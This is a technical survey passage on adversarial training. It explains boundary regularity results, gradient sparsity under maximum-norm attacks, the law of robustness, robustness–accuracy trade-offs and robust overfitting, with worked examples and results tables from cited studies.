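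The opening and closing of an optimal region are therefore optimal, and so is every region between them. Bungert and colleagues draw a smooth boundary through the space between the two. This is difficult near points where the opening and closing share a boundary, because there is no room to smooth it. There, the proof combines two bounds on how fast the boundary can turn, proportional to t^{1−α} and t^{α/2}, where α can be chosen freely. At α = 2/3, both exponents equal 1/3. Bungert and colleagues do not claim that 1/3 is the best possible exponent, and they leave open whether a C^{1,1} solution always exists.

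The theorem guarantees that a regular solution exists, but others can be irregular. The earlier example with four data points at the corners of a square has optimal regions with arbitrarily jagged boundaries. Even the largest and smallest optimal regions can have boundary points near which the boundary is not the graph of a function. All these regions have the same robust risk, so the training objective does not favor the regular one.

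For data with well-behaved densities, every optimal boundary lies close to the Bayes boundary when ε is small, but it could still be irregular. Morris and colleagues note that nobody knows whether an arbitrary solution has any regularity in their setting.

*A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training* (2024) describes earlier work on how the boundary moves as a small budget grows. That work found the motion to be, to leading order, a weighted mean curvature flow. In the unweighted version, each part of the boundary moves towards the inside of its bend at a speed proportional to its curvature. In two dimensions, a bend of radius 0.1 moves ten times as fast as one of radius 1. Small wiggles therefore disappear first, and the boundary gets shorter.

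### A theorem for two-layer networks

Neural networks cannot represent every region, so the boundary results do not apply to them directly. Lunk and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU units,

f(x) = b₀ + Σ aᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

Saliency maps show how strongly each pixel affects a network's output. They usually look like noise after ordinary training, but after adversarial training most of the map is nearly blank and a few pixels stand out. A saliency map is a picture of the input gradient, so to explain this difference, researchers asked why adversarial training leads to sparse gradients.

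For n training examples with two classes, their objective is

empirical risk + ε TV_ε(f) + λ · ½ Σ (aᵢ² + ‖wᵢ‖₂²).

The second term is the nonlocal total variation from the convex relaxation, computed on the training set, and the third is weight decay.

The theorem describes what happens as n and m go to infinity and ε goes to zero, provided that

(log n)^{3/2} / (ε√n) → 0, 1 / (ε√m) → 0, and λ/ε → α, with α positive and finite.

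Some subsequence of the minimisers then converges, with probability one, to a function with the lowest possible clean risk. Among all functions with that clean risk and a finite Barron semi-norm, the limit minimises

∫ ‖∇f(x)‖_* (ρ₀(x) + ρ₁(x)) dx + α[f]_B.

The integral is the average slope of f over the data, measured in the dual norm. The Barron semi-norm [f]_B is the smallest weight-decay penalty at which an arbitrarily wide network can represent f. The theorem also assumes that the data have continuous densities on a bounded domain, that their total density is positive everywhere on it, and that some function with a finite Barron semi-norm achieves the lowest clean risk. The loss must be Lipschitz in the network's output, as cross-entropy is.

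The first two conditions ensure that the penalty can select among functions with equal clean risk. A finite sample distorts the risk by roughly 1/√n, and a finite network approximates the limit with an error of about 1/√m. If these errors were as large as ε, they could hide the differences in the penalty. Setting m = n and ε = λ = n^{−1/3} satisfies all three conditions, but convergence may be slow. With a million examples, ε is 0.01 and the first quantity is still about 5.

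The third condition makes weight decay as strong as the adversarial term in the limit, and weight decay controls the Lipschitz constant. Unit i contributes a slope of at most |aᵢ|‖wᵢ‖₂, which cannot exceed ½(aᵢ² + ‖wᵢ‖₂²). Summing over the units shows that the network's Lipschitz constant, in the Euclidean norm, is at most the weight-decay sum. A very steep rise between two separated classes therefore has a large weight-decay penalty, even though its adversarial penalty is zero.

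### Why maximum-norm attacks favour sparse gradients

The gradients (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have the same Euclidean length, but their dual norms under a maximum-norm budget are 1 and 1.4. Among equally steep functions, the penalty is therefore smaller for those that vary along few coordinates. Under a Euclidean budget, the two gradients have the same penalty.

Lunk and colleagues illustrate this with two-dimensional data whose labels are random in a central square, so any boundary there allows the lowest clean risk. After ordinary training, the boundary in the square oscillated wildly. After training against maximum-norm attacks, parts of it ran parallel to the axes, and after training against Euclidean attacks, it was roughly diagonal.

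They also trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with several maximum-norm budgets and a fixed amount of weight decay. Even small budgets, which barely changed clean accuracy, clearly lowered the average sum of absolute gradient entries and left more entries close to zero. Existing 50-layer networks trained on ImageNet showed the same pattern. Few entries were exactly zero, so the gradients were only approximately sparse.

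Counting small entries can be misleading, because shrinking the whole gradient also produces more of them. The Hoyer measure avoids this problem. For a gradient g with d entries it is

(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1).

The sparsity measure of g is 0 if all entries of g have the same size, 1 if only one is nonzero, and about 0.59 for (1, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying g by a constant does not change it. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the measure rose with the training budget.

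For a test closer to the theorem, Lunk and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 4,096 hidden units to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10:

| Training | Hoyer sparsity of the gradients |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with or without weight decay | about 0.12 |
| Adversarial | 0.20 |
| Total-variation objective | 0.22 |

In the residual networks, weight decay alone hardly changed the measure. Training against Euclidean attacks reduced the sum of absolute gradient entries but did not increase Hoyer sparsity. This is good evidence that the choice of norm causes the sparsity, since other effects of adversarial training should appear under both norms. However, the theorem does not explain why sparsity rises with the budget, because it describes only the limit as ε goes to zero.

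The main limitation is that the objective penalises changes in the network's output, while standard adversarial training penalises increases in the loss. The two agree for the 0–1 loss, and for the absolute loss when outputs stay between 0 and 1, but they differ for most losses, including cross-entropy. Lunk and colleagues used cross-entropy in their experiments and found that the two methods gave similar results. They expect a theorem for standard adversarial training to contain the gradient of the loss instead, but think it would be hard to prove.

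The theorem also does not cover deeper networks or weight decay that vanishes faster than ε. It applies to networks that minimise the objective or whose objective value exceeds the minimum by much less than ε. Gradient-based training may not get that close.

### Why a small Lipschitz constant takes many parameters

A small network may be unable to fit its training data with a small Lipschitz constant, whatever penalty one uses. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n training examples with d coordinates each and a model with p parameters. The labels contain noise, which no function of the input can predict on new data. If the model's mean squared training error is below the noise variance by a fixed amount, it has fitted some of the noise. Its Lipschitz constant is then, with high probability, at least of order

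√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. With as many parameters as data points, this is √d. Keeping the Lipschitz constant bounded as d grows takes about nd parameters, or d times as many. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, nd is about 47 million.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, such as the uniform distribution on a sphere. Under isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant L deviates sizeably from its average with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 at random. A fixed function cannot often be near both values, so it is near at least one of them with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance that the function fits all n labels is then at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinct functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²).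 This is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound above.

The law is compatible with the result for separated classes. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so a function with a small Lipschitz constant can fit any labels on them, for example by placing a smooth bump at each training point. But storing the positions of n bumps in d dimensions takes about nd numbers, so a small network cannot represent this function.

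There is no similar law for the average slope. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data with an exponentially small average squared gradient, even if its Lipschitz constant is large. Such a function can be flat except on narrow bumps that new inputs almost never hit. For two-layer networks, the Barron norm also has no trade-off with network size.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. They assumed that the images have an effective dimension of 15 to 150 instead of 784, in which case the law predicts 1 to 10 million parameters. They call the comparison highly speculative, partly because the experiments measured robust accuracy on new images under maximum-norm attacks, while the law concerns training error and a Euclidean Lipschitz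 constant. Yang and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger network on MNIST in ten different ways, and the larger one had the lower local slope every time, which is consistent with the law.

The law does not apply to a model that stops training before it fits the noise. The bound is also weaker without isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a lower bound of order √(n/p) for arbitrary distributions, which leaves open the possibility that about n parameters are enough for a smooth fit. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later work extended the law from squared loss to a broad family of losses, including common classification losses.

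## What does the penalty cost in accuracy on clean data?

Adversarially trained networks usually classify unaltered images less accurately than ordinary networks of the same design. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) reports a comparison on CIFAR-10 in which PGD training with a budget of 8/255 raised accuracy under attack from 0.8% to 45.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. Writing the robust risk as clean risk plus a penalty gives an upper limit on this drop in accuracy, but the limit applies only to the training data.

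### An upper limit on the cost

Write R for the clean risk. Let f₀ be a function in the hypothesis class with the lowest clean risk, and f_ε one with the lowest robust risk. Since f_ε minimises the sum of clean risk and penalty,

R(f_ε) + P_ε(f_ε) ≤ R(f₀) + P_ε(f₀).

Rearranging gives

R(f_ε) − R(f₀) ≤ P_ε(f₀) − P_ε(f_ε).

The left side is the extra clean risk of the robust function, which cannot be negative. It is at most the amount by which the penalty falls, and the difference between the two sides is the reduction in robust risk. The extra clean risk also cannot exceed P_ε(f₀), the ordinary function's penalty, so robust training adds little clean risk if the ordinary function is already fairly robust. It adds none if that penalty is no larger than the robust function's, in which case f₀ minimises the robust risk too.

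In the earlier example with two classes on a line, the thresholds 1.5 and 0.9 tie for the lowest robust risk. Moving from 1.5 to 0.9 raises the clean risk by 0.025 and lowers the penalty from 0.05 to 0.025. Robust training may return either threshold, so it raises the clean risk by 0 or 0.025, depending on how it breaks the tie. For the threshold at 0.9, the inequality holds with equality when f₀ is the threshold at 1.5. If f₀ is instead the Bayes classifier with three boundary points, whose penalty is 0.15, the limit on the increase in clean risk is 0.125. The limit is tightest when f₀ is the clean minimiser with the smallest penalty.

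With the 0–1 loss, the inequality directly limits the drop in accuracy. With other losses, clean loss and clean accuracy can both rise. Suppose one classifier has margins of 5, 5 and −0.1 on three inputs, and another has a margin of 0.5 on each. The average logistic loss is 0.25 for the first and 0.47 for the second, but the first classifies only two inputs correctly and the second classifies all three correctly. A penalty that reduces confidence can therefore raise the clean loss and still improve accuracy.

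The inequality also compares the two functions on the distribution used to train them. If that is the training set, the inequality limits the extra training loss but not the extra loss on new data, where the robust function may do much worse than f₀, or better.

### Features too weak to survive an attack

Suppose two classes, +1 and −1, are equally common. Inputs are normally distributed around μ for class +1 and around −μ for class −1, with independent coordinates of variance 1. The vector μ has one coordinate of 1.5 and a hundred of 0.1. Each of these hundred coordinates alone predicts the class with only 54% accuracy, but together they are useful.

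Consider a linear rule that predicts the sign of w·x. For class +1, w·x has mean w·μ and standard deviation ‖w‖₂, and a maximum-norm adversary can lower it by ε‖w‖₁. Therefore

clean accuracy = Φ(w·μ / ‖w‖₂) and robust accuracy = Φ((w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

The rule with the highest clean accuracy is w = μ. Its w·μ is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25 and its ‖w‖₂ is 1.80, so its clean accuracy is Φ(1.80), or 96.4%. The weak coordinates contribute only 1 of the 3.25 but 10 of the 11.5 in ‖w‖₁. With a budget of 0.1, the adversary subtracts 0.1‖w‖₁ = 1.15 from the 3.25, which leaves a robust accuracy of 87.8%.

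For nonnegative weights, the adversary in effect subtracts ε from every coordinate of μ. The best robust rule therefore reduces each coordinate of μ by ε and sets any negative result to zero. At ε = 0.1, only the strong coordinate is still nonzero.

| Budget ε | Ordinary rule: clean | Ordinary rule: robust | Robust rule: clean | Robust rule: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96.4% | 93.1% | 95.9% | 93.7% |
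| 0.1 | 96.4% | 87.8% | 93.3% | 91.9% |
| 0.2 | 96.4% | 70.1% | 93.3% | 90.3% |
| 0.3 | 96.4% | 45.6% | 93.3% | 88.5% |

At ε = 0.1, robust training lowers clean accuracy by 3.1 percentage points. The penalty falls from 8.6 points to 1.4, so the inequality allows clean accuracy to drop by up to 7.2 points. Robust accuracy rises by the remaining 4.1 points. The reduction in clean accuracy stays the same between ε = 0.1 and 0.3 because the rule has no more weak coordinates to drop.

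No classifier can exceed 91.9% accuracy under attack at this budget, whatever its shape or size and however much data it is trained on. The adversary can shift every class +1 input by −0.1 in each coordinate and every class −1 input by +0.1. This moves the class means to ±(1.4, 0, …, 0), where the best possible accuracy is Φ(1.4) ≈ 91.9%.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, study a sharper version of this example. Their strong feature equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other d features are normal with variance 1 and mean η times the label. Averaging these weak features gives a clean accuracy above 99% if η is at least 3/√d. But an adversary with a budget of 2η can change their means from η to −η, so they point to the wrong class. The paper proves that any classifier with clean accuracy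 of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

pδ / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19δ, where δ is the error rate on clean data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The bound follows from comparing two groups of inputs that no classifier can tell apart. Inputs in the first group have a misleading strong feature and have not been attacked. Inputs in the second belong to the opposite class and have a correct strong feature, but an adversary has reversed their weak features. A classifier that labels the first group correctly therefore labels the second incorrectly. The second group is p/(1 − p) times as large, or 19 times when p = 0.95, so for each error on clean data, a classifier can label at most 19 attacked inputs correctly. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate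 with or without an attack, as long as the attack budget is below 1.

This theorem and the Gaussian example assume that useful features are small enough for the adversary to erase or reverse. The classes overlap in both because normal distributions extend without limit. The conflict between robustness and clean accuracy can therefore persist with infinite data, but it need not exist when classes are well separated.

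### Exact trade-off curves for linear regression

In linear regression, even a function with the correct weights can have an unnecessarily large robust risk. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, calculate how much clean risk it takes to reduce it. Their features are independent standard normal variables, the answer is w₀·x plus normal noise of variance σ², and the adversary has a Euclidean budget. The clean risk of weights w is

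R = σ² + ‖w − w₀‖₂².

The residual is also normal, so its mean absolute value is √(2R/π). Substituting this into the exact penalty for linear regression gives

robust risk = R + 2ε√(2R/π) ‖w‖₂ + ε²‖w‖₂².

For weights of a given length, both risks are lowest when w points in the same direction as w₀. The best trade-offs therefore multiply all the true weights by the same factor s between 0 and 1. Javanmard and colleagues obtain the whole curve by minimising λ times the clean risk plus the robust risk for every λ ≥ 0. With σ² = 1, ‖w₀‖₂ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the formulas give:

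| Factor s | Clean risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.6 | 1.16 | 1.77 |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0.4 | 1.36 | 1.77 |

Shrinking the weights by the first 20% raises the clean risk by only 0.04 and lowers the robust risk by 0.20, because the clean risk is flat near its minimum, while the robust risk is still sloped there. Lowering the robust risk from 1.77 to its minimum of 1.76 raises the clean risk by another 0.07. Shrinking the weights further raises both risks.

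When the budget is small, this trade-off arises only if there is noise. If σ = 0, the formula implies that the true weights minimise both risks for every ε below √(2/π), about 0.80. In the one-point regression example, a small budget also left the perfect fit unchanged.

These curves assume that the learner knows the data distribution. For training on n examples with p features, Javanmard and colleagues derive the two risks from an optimisation problem with five variables. The derivation lets n and p grow in proportion, but its predictions closely match simulations with 1,000 features. When there are fewer examples than features, training against a small or moderate budget lowers the clean risk on new data. This benefit weakens with more examples. With ten examples per feature, increasing the budget barely changes the clean risk at first, then raises it. As n/p goes to infinity, adversarial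 training can reach each point on the best possible trade-off curve with a suitable training budget.

The penalty can raise or lower clean risk, depending on the amount of data. With few examples, shrinking the weights keeps the model from fitting noise, as in ridge regression, and this benefit outweighs the bias it adds. With many examples, the model would fit little noise even without the penalty, so the added bias outweighs the benefit.

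### Separating the perturbation from the lack of data

Linear regression restricts the learned function to a straight line. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, assume only that the true function f is smooth, and ask how well the best possible method can do on the hardest such function. This is the minimax risk. For squared error, they measure the expected value of

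sup (f̂(x′) − f(x))²,

where f̂ is the estimated function and the supremum runs over the perturbed inputs x′ within a distance r of x. The comparison is with the true value f(x) instead of the noisy answer y, so the noise itself does not add to the risk.

Let β be the smoothness of f. For β up to 1, f changes by at most a constant times t^β over a distance t. For larger β, it has correspondingly smooth derivatives. With n examples and d coordinates, the minimax risk is, up to constant factors,

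r^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d)).

The first term remains even with infinite data, because the exact function f has different values at x and x′. Greater smoothness reduces this term only until β reaches 1, because even a very smooth function can have a slope, which changes its value over a distance r by an amount proportional to r. The second term is the usual error from having a finite sample.

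The attack changes the order of the total risk only when the first term is larger. For β = 1 and d = 2, this happens when r exceeds n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 examples. For d = 20 and the same number of examples, the threshold is about 0.66, which is large because each coordinate ranges from 0 to 1. These thresholds are only orders of magnitude, because the rates leave out constants. They suggest that in high dimensions the shortage of data can dominate the error even when the attack is large.

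Peng and Yang achieve the optimal rate by dividing the input space into cells and fitting a polynomial to the data near each one. The width of the neighbourhood used for each fit is proportional to the larger of the attack size r and n^(−1/(2β + d)), the usual choice without an attack. With β = 2, d = 2 and a million examples, the usual width is about 0.1, and the attack dominates the risk when r is above 0.01. An attack of size 0.05 therefore makes predictions worse but doesn't require a wider neighbourhood, and the method's clean error still decreases at the best possible rate. This is consistent with the linear-regression curves, because clean error can increase by a constant factor without changing the rate.

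An estimator can have low average clean error and still have high error under attack. If it is wrong only at isolated points, its average clean error is zero, but, as with classifiers, the adversary can move any nearby input to one of those points. The optimal method avoids this by controlling the error throughout each neighbourhood. Peng and Yang leave open whether adversarial training also achieves the minimax rate.

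### Why real networks lose accuracy

For image classifiers at the usual perturbation budgets, accuracy and robustness don't seem to conflict on the training set, because the classes are far enough apart for some function to have zero 0–1 loss and zero penalty. The inequality then implies no loss of training accuracy. If robust training still lowers test accuracy, either it has failed to find such a function or the function it found does worse on new images.

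The conflict could still be unavoidable on new images. Tsipras and colleagues point out that models sometimes beat people on benchmarks, perhaps by using brittle features that people ignore, and robust training would make those features unusable. Raghunathan and colleagues reply that imperceptible perturbations do not fool people, so an accurate and robust classifier must exist. But this argument only shows that a robust classifier can match human accuracy, which may be lower than the best model's. Earlier studies cited by Yang and colleagues give stronger evidence that the conflict is avoidable. They used optimal transport to calculate a lower bound on the robust error of any classifier on standard datasets, and the bound was zero at typical perturbation budgets.

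Raghunathan and colleagues instead attribute the drop in accuracy to limited data, and show that even correctly labelled extra examples can make a model worse. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1), there is no noise, and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with answer 1. The minimum-norm solution is (0, 0, 1). Now add the perturbed input (1, 1, 0), whose correct answer is also 1. The minimum-norm solution that fits both points is (0.5, 0.5, 1). The error in the first weight falls from 1 to 0.5, but the error in the second rises from 0 to 0.5.

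If the two features are uncorrelated, with variance 1 for the first and 10 for the second, the clean error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. If both have variance 1, it falls from 1 to 0.5. The extra example does harm when it shifts the error in the weights toward a direction in which inputs vary a lot. Once the examples span all directions, the true weights are the only solution, and the extra example no longer raises the clean error. In Javanmard and colleagues' setting, by contrast, a perturbation can change the correct answer, and the conflict between clean and robust accuracy remains even with infinite data.

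Robust self-training, a method from earlier work, uses unlabelled inputs to avoid the problem. It trains an ordinary model, uses that model to label the extra inputs, and then trains a robust model on all the data. In the example, the weights that fit the training point and give the same answer after the perturbation have the form (a, 1 − a, 1). The method chooses the ones whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. These are (10/11, 1/11, 1), and their clean error is only 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the robust model's clean error is never larger than the ordinary model's, and that its robust error equals its clean error.

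On CIFAR-10, they added 500,000 unlabelled images and tested the networks with 20-step PGD at 8/255:

| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

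The extra images reduced the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and PGD training from 7.9 percentage points to 4.6, so limited data seems to explain a substantial part of the gap.

The effect of the amount of labelled data is less clear. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the labelled training set grows. In Tsipras and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training helped clean accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST, and hurt it when there were many. Both findings can be right if the drop first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks. Min and co-authors proved in 2020 that this happens in a simple model when the adversary is weak. They also proved that the trade-off never disappears in that model if the adversary is strong enough to change the correct answer.

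Yang and colleagues attribute more of the accuracy loss to training methods. Their robust networks did much better on training images than on test images, both with and without attacks. Adding dropout to TRADES or to robust self-training narrowed this gap and improved both clean and robust test accuracy. This would be unexpected if accuracy and robustness were unavoidably in conflict, though it does not prove that the whole loss is avoidable. At the usual perturbation budgets for images, the evidence favours limited data and imperfect training over an inherent conflict as the explanation.

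### When a worst-case penalty improves clean accuracy

Like any regulariser, a penalty can lower the error on new data, although it cannot lower the smallest possible training loss. Virtual adversarial training was an early success. Its penalty, like that of TRADES, does not use the correct label, so the method can also learn from unlabelled inputs. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015), it beat every other method on MNIST except one based on an advanced generative model, both with all the labels and with only some of them. A later version in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) achieved the best results of its time on SVHN and CIFAR-10 with few labels. That version also used a term that encourages confident predictions, so the worst-case penalty may not explain all of the improvement.

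Dropping the label does not by itself explain the difference in clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues report that a related label-free method, tuned for robustness at 8/255 and given the same 500,000 unlabelled images, reached only 83.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly less than TRADES achieved without those images. They attribute the lower accuracy to the method's objective, which rewards stable predictions on the unlabelled images whether or not they are correct.

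SMART applies a similar penalty when adapting a pretrained language model to a new task. Words are discrete, so Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, let the adversary perturb the embeddings, the vectors that represent the words inside the model. The budget is 10⁻⁵ per coordinate. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, SMART improved the language model BERT on the development sets:

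| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | SMART |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 63.5% | 71.2% |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | 84.1% | 87.7% |
| Entailment, contradiction or neither? (MNLI) | 84.5% | 85.6% |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 92.9% | 93.0% |

RTE and MRPC have the smallest training sets of the four, so the pattern fits the linear-regression result that the penalty helps most when data are scarce. However, SMART also penalises changes from the model's earlier predictions during fine-tuning, and these figures do not separate the two effects.

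Adversarial examples can also improve clean accuracy on large datasets. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, from 84.5% to 85.2%. As usual, training only on adversarial examples reduced accuracy, from 81.7% to 78.2% for the smaller EfficientNet-B3. Finishing the training on clean images brought B3 back to 81.5% and took B7 to 84.8%, slightly above its accuracy with ordinary training.

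AdvProp, a method from Xie and colleagues, minimises the clean loss plus the loss on adversarial examples, with changes of 1 to 4 per pixel value on the 0–255 scale. It uses separate batch normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images. These layers rescale a network's internal signals using averages over a batch. Xie and colleagues argue that the two kinds of image have different statistics, so shared averages would be wrong for both. After training, AdvProp discards the batch normalisation layers used for adversarial images.

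In AdvProp, the adversary attacks a second network that shares most of its weights with the final one but normalises its signals differently. The robustness penalty applies to this second network and affects the final one only through the shared weights, so it can improve their features without requiring the final network to be robust. AdvProp therefore does not minimise the clean risk plus the robustness penalty of a single function. Clean accuracy rose by at least 0.6 percentage points for networks larger than EfficientNet-B4 and by at most 0.4 for smaller ones, which suggests that the method mainly reduces overfitting.

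The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the type of perturbation. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image. Clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, while accuracy under such attacks rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. Robust self-training raised the two figures further, to 95.8% and 75.1%. Robustness to these changes helps on ordinary images because new photographs vary in angle and position. Worst-case changes to individual pixels have no obvious counterpart in new photographs.

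### Recent attempts to narrow the gap

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) propose giving different training images different perturbation budgets. They identified CIFAR-10 images that the network classified correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget could make it misclassify. Reducing the perturbations of these images during training hardly changed the network's final robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Robustness fell sharply when they reduced the perturbations of the other images instead. This suggests that ordinary adversarial training loses some clean accuracy by fully perturbing the easily attacked images, which adds little robustness. The full method combines the smaller perturbations with a second penalty, which encourages the prediction on a mixture of two perturbed versions of an image to match the mixture of the predictions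 on the unperturbed versions.

*ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on CIFAR-10 with the same network, a perturbation budget of 8/255 in training and no extra data. The network is fairly small, so the figures compare the methods under equal conditions but are not records. The records are listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose entries differ in network size and training data.

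| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.00% | 53.41% | 49.12% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 84.94% | 50.23% | 47.51% |
| TRADES, β = 9 | 82.40% | 53.12% | 49.88% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 82.62% | 56.48% | 51.07% |
| ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 83.75% | 56.51% | 51.25% |
| ExGrad, R = 1.2 | 79.77% | 59.23% | 49.96% |

Adversarial weight perturbation also makes a worst-case change to the network's weights while computing each update. ExGrad computes gradients on clean images, on adversarial images, and on adversarial images with the network's weights perturbed. It takes a small trial step along each gradient, measures how much the margins on the adversarial images improve, and uses those measurements to combine the gradients. The three coefficients add up to 1 but may be negative, and R limits their size.

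On CIFAR-10, ExGrad with R = 0.8 is about one percentage point more accurate than weight perturbation on clean images and about equal under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the same setting raised clean accuracy from 53.96% to 57.80% and AutoAttack accuracy by 1.75 points. With a larger R, PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 continues to rise, but clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy fall. A comparison using only PGD would therefore have made the larger R look like a reasonable trade of clean accuracy for robustness.

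In ExGrad, the coefficient of the clean gradient soon became negative for most batches. If the coefficients are −0.2 for the clean loss and 1.2 for the adversarial loss, and we ignore the weight perturbation, the combined loss equals the clean loss plus 1.2 times the penalty, because the adversarial loss is the clean loss plus the penalty. ExGrad therefore still reduces the clean loss, but it gives the robustness penalty more weight than ordinary adversarial training does.

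## How strong should the penalty be, and does it carry over to new data?

Training computes the robustness penalty only at the training points, so a network can resist attacks near those points and still be easy to attack near new ones. In *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) mention a CIFAR-10 network that, under PGD attack, correctly classified about 96% of its training images but only 47% of the test images.

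The penalty can be zero on the training set and large on new data, as an artificial example shows. Suppose there are 100 possible inputs, all with correct label 0. Each set S of these inputs has one extra point z_S that never occurs as clean data and that an adversary can reach only from the inputs in S. The function f_S outputs 1 at z_S and 0 everywhere else. If the training set contains 20 of the inputs, training may pick the f_S whose S consists of the other 80. Its clean risk and its penalty on the training set are both zero, but the adversary can fool it on 80% of all inputs.

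### Robust overfitting

With real networks, the penalty on new data can grow while the robust training loss is still falling. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a large residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against maximum-norm attacks of 8/255, cutting the learning rate tenfold after epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, the network misclassified 43.2% of test images under attack. By the end of training, this robust error had risen to 51.4%. They call this robust overfitting. In ordinary deep learning, longer training usually doesn't harm test performance.

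The table compares the network at the end of training with the checkpoint that had the lowest robust test error. The penalty is the robust error minus the clean error, which is a lower bound on P_ε under the 0–1 loss because PGD can miss adversarial examples.

| Dataset and budget | Clean error: best, end | Robust error: best, end | Penalty: best, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 10.2%, 10.0% | 39.0%, 45.6% | 28.8, 35.6 |
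| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 13.9%, 13.4% | 43.2%, 51.4% | 29.3, 38.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 47.3%, 45.9% | 71.9%, 78.6% | 24.6, 32.7 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.0%, 50.5% | 62.7%, 85.5% | 25.7, 35.0 |

On the first three datasets, the clean error improves slightly, so the deterioration is entirely in the penalty term. On ImageNet, both the clean error and the penalty term get worse, but the errors there fluctuated widely towards the end.

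Robust overfitting differs from the catastrophic overfitting of one-step training, which shows up under a stronger attack on the training images. A network with robust overfitting does resist attacks on its training images, so the problem shows up only on held-out images.

The simplest remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them during training and kept the checkpoint that did best. For an 18-layer network this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.7% of the checkpoint that was best on the test set itself. They then tried other remedies on the same architecture:

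| Remedy | Robust error at the end | Lowest during training |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on absolute weights | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| Cutout (masks part of each image) | 48.8% | 46.7% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images and labels) | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| 500,000 extra unlabelled images | 47.1% | 40.2% |

The weight penalties were either too weak to stop the overfitting or so strong that the network underfitted. Only the extra images, combined with early stopping, clearly improved on early stopping alone. Larger networks had lower robust error, but they overfitted too.

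Stopping time also affects comparisons between methods. Under the same attack, early-stopped PGD training had a robust error of 43.2% and early-stopped TRADES had 45.0%. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Raghunathan and colleagues, TRADES led PGD training by almost ten points, and different stopping times may explain much of that lead.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central failure mode, which early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that even after such remedies, robust accuracy was around 80% on training data and 60% on test data. More data helps, including good synthetic images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites a scaling study on CIFAR-10 in which robust accuracy levelled off near 90%, partly because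 some attacked images also fool people. For those images, the assumption that the label stays fixed within the budget fails, so more data would not help.

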